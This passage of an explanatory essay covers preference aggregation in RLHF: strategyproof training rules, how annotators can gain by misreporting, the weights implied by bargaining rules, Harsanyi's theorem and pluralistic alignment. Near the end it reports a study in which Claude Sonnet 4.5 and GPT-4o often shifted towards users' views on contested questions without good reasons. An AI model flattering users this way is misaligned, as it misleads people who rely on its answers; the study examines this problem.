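A user can also gain from the same lie under pooled training, because pooled training follows the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that this can give annotators an incentive to misreport. The survey concludes that developers should treat data collection as an incentive-design problem, which includes deciding whom to ask and which comparisons to show.

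### The price of a strategyproof rule

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that users can manipulate two training methods designed for users who disagree. One, from Zhong and colleagues, maximises a cautious estimate of the sum of rewards. The other, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the lowest reward.

The counterexample for the sum has two users and two responses. The first user cares only about one feature of a response, and the second user cares only about another. Response a has 1/2 of each feature, while b has 3/4 of the first and none of the second. If both users are honest, a wins with a total of 1 to b's 3/4, and the first user gets 1/2. Now suppose the first user pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first. Their reported reward for a drops to 0, so b wins by 3/4 to 1/2, and the first user gets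 3/4. The same lie also makes b win under MaxMin-RLHF if the second user gives each feature half the weight that the first user truly gives the first feature.

A single liar can also destroy almost all the welfare that the sum would have achieved with honest reports. For example, one response may be valuable to everyone except the liar, while the other has a tiny amount of what the liar wants and a great deal of a feature that nobody cares about. If the liar claims to care enormously about the useless feature, the second response wins. The lie works because the liar reports the largest rewards allowed, while each honest user's rewards are much smaller. With three or more users, rescaling everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1 would defeat the lie, since all the honest users prefer the first response.

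Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k users, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total value. Their proof treats a training problem as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to lotteries. Suppose each user values a different favourite at 1, all users value the same second choice at just under 1, and every other option is worth almost nothing. The shared second choice has a total value of nearly k. A method that follows one user, whether fixed or chosen at random, selects that user's favourite, which has a total value of about 1. Rules that only ever choose between two fixed options are also strategyproof, but they do badly when nobody values either option.

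With a thousand users, the guarantee is a thousandth of the best sum. This worst case requires an option that nearly satisfies everyone but is nobody's favourite, an extreme version of B.

### Taking the median

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. They assume that each user's reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that policies can adjust the average amount of each feature independently, within fixed limits. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has three steps:

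1. Fit each user's weights to that user's n comparisons, and form a confidence set around them.
2. For each feature, take the median of the users' weights. Repeat this for every combination of weights in the confidence sets.
3. Choose the policy with the highest reward under the least favourable of these medians.

If the weights are known exactly, the best policy has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of the rest. Only the sign of each median matters, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. A user who likes a feature gains nothing by exaggerating a positive weight, because this doesn't change the median's sign, and reporting a negative weight could only make the result worse for that user.

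Estimated weights leave a small incentive to lie. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a user can gain at most κ√(d/n), where κ is large if the user's comparisons contain little information about some of the possible policies. If everybody is honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about

√(d/k) + κ\*k√(d/n),

where κ\* measures how little the comparisons reveal about the best policy. The bound also holds if users exaggerate in whatever way is always best for them, because such a user never reverses the sign of a weight.

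Both terms are small only under strong conditions. The first shrinks as users are added only if the median weight approaches the average weight. This happens when weights are spread symmetrically around their average, but not, for example, when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. The proof assumes that the median always approaches the average. The second term is small only with a lot of data. With 100 users and ten features, k√(d/n) falls to 0.1 only when each user has made ten million comparisons, though the true error may be much smaller than the bound.

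The assumption about features also excludes many ordinary choices. In the three-user example, the features would be the probabilities of A, B, C and S. A developer can't adjust these independently, because they have to add up to 1.

### Voting on one query at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the theorem in a similar way. They treat the model's work as a series of queries, each a choice between two given responses, and assume that users' rewards are linear in known features. For each query, they take the user's reward for the first response minus the reward for the second, and multiply it by the model's probability of picking the first minus one half. The user's welfare is the average of these products over all queries.

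Each user's fitted rewards determine a vote on every query. The developer can combine the votes by majority or by any other rule under which an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely and a unanimous vote always decides the query. Every such rule is strategyproof, so no user can gain by misreporting preferences. A user's welfare is a sum with one term per query, and the user's report affects each term only through the vote on that query. Voting for the response they prefer can't reduce that term, and an honest report produces that vote on every query. The rules are also *unanimous*, meaning that if all users have the same preferences, the model does exactly what they want.

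The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only if users can rank whole policies in any order. Here, a user's preference between two responses to a query doesn't depend on what the model does on other queries. The proof that users can't gain by lying also assumes that each query has only two responses. If A, B, C and S were four responses to one prompt, users would again have reasons to lie. A language model can give countless responses, so the proof applies only when the model chooses between two drafts rather than writing freely.

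The result also limits what Alamdari and colleagues' conjecture could cover. Suppose an environment offers two actions in every situation, and actions don't affect which situation comes next. An odd number of users can then choose each action by majority vote, which is strategyproof and has no dictator. A general theorem about policies would have to exclude such environments.

Following a randomly chosen user on each query belongs to the same family of rules, because a response's probability is its share of the votes. It gives every user the same expected welfare as drawing one user and following them on all queries. The developer doesn't need a separate model for each user, since one model that picks responses with suitable probabilities can match this welfare exactly or as closely as desired.

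In the three-user example, nobody can gain by lying under the random-user rule, because a user's report matters only if the rule draws that user, and then naming their true favourite is best for them. But B is nobody's favourite, so the rule never selects it, and user 1 can expect only 3.3 instead of the 7 that B would give.

The random-user rule can do worse than tossing a coin on every query. Suppose nine users prefer one response by 1 and a tenth prefers the other by 10. Total welfare is higher with the tenth user's choice, but the rule picks the majority's choice 90 per cent of the time. Relative to a coin toss, its expected total welfare is −0.4, while the best possible is 0.5. Majority voting does slightly worse, at −0.5.

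### Four sets of human choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much welfare the random-user rule would lose on real preferences. They fitted a reward model to each person's choices in four datasets:

- Kidney allocation, in which people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, about 400 times each.
- Community Alignment, with 2,387 people's choices between language-model responses.
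- 412 Food Rescue, in which 19 people connected with a food charity chose who should receive donations.
- Moral Machine, in which people chose which of two groups to save in trolley problems.

The loss is a share of the largest total gain over coin tosses that any policy could achieve.

| | Average size of the majority | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 83% | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 80% | 26.0% |
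| 412 Food Rescue | 76% | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 70% | 41.8% |

The loss is smaller when people agree more, because a randomly chosen user is then more likely to choose what most others want. None of the datasets comes close to the worst case. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly agreed on which features counted in a recipient's favour but differed over how much each should count.

On Community Alignment, some people did worse than under coin tosses, whether the developer used the sum, pooled training or the random-user rule. When the researchers assumed very consistent choices, welfare varied least between people under the random-user rule. The developer can prevent people from doing worse than under coin tosses by maximising the sum subject to a minimum welfare for each person, but this brings back the incentive to exaggerate.

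These figures show how much a strategyproof rule would reduce total fitted reward if everyone were honest, not how often people lie or how much harm this does. Because the figures add up fitted rewards, people who chose more consistently count for more. The Moral Machine figure is especially uncertain, because in a separate check on 200 participants, the fitted models predicted only 60 per cent of held-out choices. Some of the apparent disagreement in that data may be noise.

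## What does each rule treat as equal between users?

A scale-invariant rule implicitly weights users' rewards, even though the developer doesn't choose the weights. If the rule is smooth, meaning that its score changes gradually with users' rewards, the policy it selects also maximizes a weighted sum of those rewards for a particular set of weights. Those weights show how the rule trades one user's reward against another's.

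### The weights behind each choice

Suppose a rule scores policies by a smooth function W of users' expected rewards, and π\* is the best policy when lotteries are allowed. Moving a small probability ε from π\* to another policy π changes the score by about

ε × [w_1(R_1(π) − R_1(π\*)) + … + w_n(R_n(π) − R_n(π\*))],

where w_i is the slope of W with respect to user i's reward at π\*. This change can't be positive, or π\* would not be the best policy. No policy therefore has a higher weighted sum w_1R_1 + … + w_nR_n than π\*.

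For the product of gains, the slope of ln(gain) is one divided by the gain. For summed quantile scores, the slope is the density of the reference distribution at the user's reward, which is high if many reference policies give the user about that much. For the sum of rewards rescaled from 0 to 1, it is one divided by the user's range, the distance between their worst and best rewards. In the three-user example, the weights and weighted sums are:

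| Rule | Weights of users 1, 2, 3 | A | B | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of gains over S | 2, 1, 1 | **28** | **28** | 20 | 12 |
| Product of gains over worst policies | 1, 1, 1 | 18 | **21** | 20 | 6 |
| Summed quantiles, measured by volume | 3, 2, 2 | 46 | **49** | 40 | 18 |
| 0-to-1 rescaling, all four listed | 1, 1, 1 | 18 | **21** | 20 | 6 |
| 0-to-1 rescaling, S left out | 3, 5, 5 | 70 | 91 | **100** | – |

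Only the ratios between the weights matter, so the table gives whole numbers. Tripling user 1's rewards would triple user 1's gain and range and cut the density to a third. The weight would then fall to a third, so user 1's weighted rewards would stay the same.

The weights alone don't determine the policy. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, A, B and every lottery over them tie at 28, including the 60/40 lottery that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects. The product of gains selects the lottery that gives everyone the same weighted gain, since user 1's gain of 8/3 counts double and the others gain 16/3 each. If user 1's scale were doubled, this lottery would have the highest total and give everyone equal gains. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that the product is the only affine-invariant rule whose choice always has both properties on some set of scales.

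Pooled training also gives each user an implied weight. Aouad and colleagues derive these weights for rewards that are linear in known features, when the differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution. If a user picks one response of a pair with probability p, the user's weight is p(1 − p), averaged over all pairs. This is largest for people who choose almost at random and close to zero for people whose choices are almost always consistent. With a single feature and a standard normal distribution, Ana would get 56 per cent of Ben's weight, so her preferences would count about 1.7 times as much as his instead of three times. Aouad and colleagues object that this discounts the people who care most. In Ana's case, though, it removes part of an advantage that came only from paying attention.

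### Who gains influence and who loses it

The product of gains equalises proportional changes, so a 1 per cent increase in one user's gain makes up for a 1 per cent decrease in another's. This favours users who gain little. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) gives an example in which two groups share an option that is worse than each group's own alternative, but someone has to try it repeatedly to find that out. The first group loses less reward by trying it, so total reward is highest if that group does all the testing. The first group then gains nothing from cooperating, because it would have run the same tests alone, while the second group learns the result without testing. The product rules this out because the first group's zero gain makes the whole product zero. Spreading the burden can lower the total gain, but Baek and Farias prove that with G groups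 the product still achieves at least a share of the order of 1/√G of the largest possible total.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each user the same fraction of the largest gain that user could have attained, so users who could have gained more receive more. *Direct-Conflict Resolution in Intent-Driven Autonomous Networks* (2024) describes the result as fair and as respecting the players' "negotiation power". Fairness can conflict with respecting that power if a user's power comes from an undeserved baseline.

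Summing quantile scores treats the same position in each user's reference distribution as equal. A user has the most influence where their distribution is densest and the least at its edges. At A, user 1 has the highest attainable reward, where the density is zero, so a small loss for user 1 would barely lower the total.

Majority voting gives every user one vote on each pair of options, regardless of how much the difference matters to that user. A small change in a reward usually doesn't change any ranking, so a vote over a fixed list has no slopes.

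A case with ten users shows what this means for people with much at stake. A cooking assistant can give recipes with full allergy warnings (Full) or without them (Brief), and both are better for everyone than the current model. In a unit that is comparable between users, but that the developer can't observe, seven users gain 10 from Full and 11 from Brief. The other three have severe allergies, and gain 100 from Full and 20 from Brief. Now suppose instead that the three have no allergies and only a slight taste for longer answers, so that they gain 0.1 and 0.02. Without lotteries, the choices are:

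| | Three users with allergies | Three users with a slight taste |
|---|---|---|
| Sum in the comparable unit | Full (370 to 137) | Brief (77.06 to 70.3) |
| Product, Kalai–Smorodinsky or 0-to-1 rescaling | Full | Full |
| Majority vote or Borda count | Brief | Brief |

The bargaining rules and the rescaled sum protect the three users with allergies because those users would lose most of their gain under Brief, while each of the others loses only a small part of theirs under Full. These rules give three users with only a slight preference the same protection, because dividing three people's rewards by a thousand doesn't change the result. The votes don't protect the users with allergies, but they stop three almost indifferent users from overruling the other seven. None of these scale-invariant rules can give the better total in both cases.

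The protection also depends on the baseline. Suppose the current model is dangerous for the users with allergies, so they gain 1,100 from Full and 1,020 from Brief. The difference is still 80 but is now a small part of their gain, so the product, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the rescaled sum all select Brief.

Fitted reward models make this worse for users who are almost indifferent. A user whose rewards are all exactly equal has no range to rescale and drops out. But if estimation errors give the same user a range of 0.001, rescaling stretches it to 0 to 1, and those errors get as much influence as another user's strong preferences.

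### Should the strength of preferences count?

*The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) contrasts the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, which treat utilities as numbers without concrete meaning, with the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, which treat them as amounts of something real, such as willingness to pay. A developer with fitted reward models has a good reason to treat utilities as Nash does, because pairwise choices don't separate how much people care from how carefully they choose. Guessing the scale of each user's utilities also gives power to whoever makes the guess. In the three-user example, that person could select A, B or C by choosing a multiplier for user 1.

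The economist John Harsanyi thought such worries exaggerated. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) gives the example of someone with a spare concert ticket who considers which friend would enjoy the concert most. People make such judgments all the time. They often get them wrong, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but that doesn't make the judgments meaningless. He accepted that some comparisons may be impossible, such as judging how much others really enjoy an obscure kind of abstract art.

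Some economists think that behaviour does reveal strength. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* develops Francis Edgeworth's nineteenth-century proposal to measure each person's utility in just noticeable differences, the smallest changes the person can detect. Applied to pairwise choices, this method leads back to the ordinary sum of fitted rewards. If a just noticeable difference is defined as one the user judges correctly 75 per cent of the time, it equals a fitted gap of ln 3, about 1.1, for every user, so Ana's hour would again count three times as much as Ben's.

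Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, note that if benefits are measured by counting noticeable steps, a more sensitive person counts as benefiting more from the same improvement. They find that other measures need assumptions too. One measures a large benefit to one person by how many people would have to receive a small benefit to match it, which assumes that benefits to different people add up. Another compares two states by how many years in the worse one are worth a year in the better one, which excludes diminishing returns to a longer life.

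Not knowing how strong people's preferences are is also different from knowing that their strength doesn't matter. A developer who selects Full in both columns of the table has decided that a thousandfold difference in three people's stakes shouldn't change the answer. This moral judgment needs a defence, even if the developer made it only for lack of data. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng argues that economists can derive demand curves without comparing people's utilities, but can't settle questions of distribution that way. Choosing a shared policy is a question of distribution whenever users disagree.

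How much this objection matters depends on what the developer knows beyond the choices. Medical evidence shows that a severe allergic reaction is worse than reading an unnecessary warning, but there is little comparable evidence about whether one person likes a formal tone more than another likes a casual one. A developer can use outside evidence without adding up fitted rewards. In the case with the dangerous baseline, cubing the gain of each user with an allergy before multiplying makes Full win again. The rule remains affine-invariant, and others can see and dispute the extra weight.

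### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi also gave an argument for weighted sums that doesn't start from comparisons between people. In a 1955 theorem, he assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries and the collective ranking of lotteries both follow expected utility theory, so that the value of a lottery is the average value of its outcomes. He also assumed a Pareto condition. In the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use, if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, then it is at least as good collectively, and if someone also finds it better, then it is collectively better. Under these assumptions, the collective value must be a weighted sum of people's utilities.

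The proof is simple for two users. Set each user's worst reward at 0, let V(a, b) be the collective value of rewards a and b, and let V(0, 0) = 0. Then compare two coin tosses:

- Heads gives rewards of a and b, and tails gives 0 and 0.
- Heads gives a and 0, and tails gives 0 and b.

Each user has the same chances in both tosses, so by the Pareto condition the two tosses are equally good. The collective value of each toss is the average value of its two outcomes, which gives V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b). If user 2 always gets 0, the collective ranking of lotteries must match user 1's, so V(a, 0) is a constant times a. Likewise, V(0, b) is a constant times b, so V(a, b) = w_1a + w_2b. The proof assumes that any reward for one user can occur together with any reward for the other. Harsanyi did not state this assumption until 1992, after others had proved the theorem without it.

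The product of gains violates one of the theorem's conditions, and which one depends on how the developer treats lotteries. Measured from S, the best lottery over A and B has a higher product of expected gains than either policy alone, but under expected utility theory a lottery can't be better than its best outcome. Averaging the products over outcomes avoids this but violates the Pareto condition, because the average can favour a policy that gives everyone a lower expected reward. Majority voting violates expected utility theory because it can produce cycles. Summing quantiles over policies doesn't produce cycles, but the implied weights vary from policy to policy, whereas Harsanyi's weights are the same for every policy. Rescaling each user's rewards to run from 0 to 1 and then adding them meets the theorem's conditions, as long as the list of options stays fixed.

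A rule that fails the conditions isn't necessarily flawed. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that if only one of two people can have something, tossing a coin for it is fairer than giving it to one of them, although the toss is no better under expected utility theory. Zhong and colleagues give an example with two equal groups, whose rewards for three options are 1, ½ and 0 for one group and 0, ½ and 1 for the other. The equally weighted sum is 1 for every option, so it doesn't favor the middle option as a compromise. The product of expected rewards is ¼ for the middle option and 0 for either extreme, but it is also ¼ for a coin toss between the extremes.

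The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Aouad and colleagues cite it to support maximising the population's average utility, but equal weights require the further principle that exchanging two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome no better or worse. That principle makes sense only if levels of well-being are comparable. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the theorem more cautiously, to justify weighted sums in general, and leave the developer to supply the weights.

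Harsanyi held that a rational and impartial person must "act as if he made quantitative interpersonal comparisons of utility", even without enough facts to make them objectively. The product's weights of 2, 1 and 1 fit this view, because they make an extra unit for user 1 count as much as two for user 2, although nobody has compared the two users. But those weights come from the baseline and the available options, so they aren't evidence of how much anyone cares.

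Amartya Sen objected that utilities inferred from choices between lotteries may not measure well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, for example, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of 4.5, while one person with 10 units and another with none have 3.2. Adding up utilities favours the equal outcome, although total well-being is the same. Harsanyi's theorem is therefore compatible with giving priority to the worse off.

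### Is a user a person or a group?

Before applying any rule, a developer has to decide who counts as a separate user. Zhong and colleagues take the parties and their weights as given, and a party can be one person or a whole group. In the three-user example, users 2 and 3 have identical rewards, so a developer might merge them into one party. With S as the baseline, the product rule then always selects A, instead of selecting it 5/9 of the time. User 1's reward rises from 8.67 to 10, and the rewards of users 2 and 3 fall from 5.33 to 4. Squaring the merged party's gain to account for its two members restores the original result. Members of small groups therefore do better when each group has equal weight, and large groups have more influence when each person does.

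Treating a group as one user also changes what its scale means. The fitted gap is 0.41 if 60 per cent of the group's choices favour a response, and 2.9 if 95 per cent do. For one person, the smaller gap may only reflect distraction, but for a group it can mean members disagree. A scale-invariant rule removes this information, so it can give a divided group as much influence as a united one.

Groups may not have stable preferences. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that narrowly defined groups may provide too little data. A developer who groups users by age or country would therefore miss disagreements within each group.

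### When one policy isn't necessary

A developer can avoid some of these choices by offering more than one policy. Halpern and colleagues learn a small set of weighted reward functions without knowing who made which choice. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that prefer the first equals the share of people who prefer it. In the three-user example, user 1's ranking with a weight of 1/3 and user 2's with a weight of 2/3 are perfectly calibrated. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard in general, but a set with on the order of 1/ε functions can always achieve an average squared error of ε. In experiments, the learned sets matched people's disagreements better than the best possible single reward function.

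The developer then trains a policy for each reward function and can use the policies in several ways. Letting each user pick a policy removes the conflict if the answers affect only that user. Showing several answers also avoids choosing between users, but gives them more to read. Drawing a policy at random for each request gives each view its share of the answers, much as the random dictator does. Merging the answers into one consensus statement brings back the question of how to weigh people's preferences. Calibration uses only the order of each function's rewards, so it doesn't show how strongly anyone prefers a response.

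Personalised models have their own drawbacks. Halpern and colleagues keep the number of policies small partly because extreme personalisation could reinforce people's biases and isolate them in echo chambers. Personalisation also doesn't help when one decision affects several people, such as which of two patients receives a kidney.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that developers shouldn't reduce pluralism to combining preferences. If an assistant adapts to each user's opinions, its answers may reflect the whole range of views across the population, while each user hears only agreement. They want disagreement to remain visible within a conversation, and ask for three kinds of behaviour:

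- *Scoping*: the assistant makes clear that a view is one of several reasonable ones.
- *Signalling*: it points out conflicts between values instead of smoothing them over.
- *Repair*: it changes its position in response to reasons, not because the user insists.

In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o often shifted towards the user's view and seldom gave good reasons for revising their answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that developers still need methods for combining preferences, and present their own method as an addition. They acknowledge that someone has to decide what counts as a principled reason. Users may disagree about that and about how often they want an assistant to challenge them, so a developer who trains one assistant for everyone still has to weigh their preferences on both.
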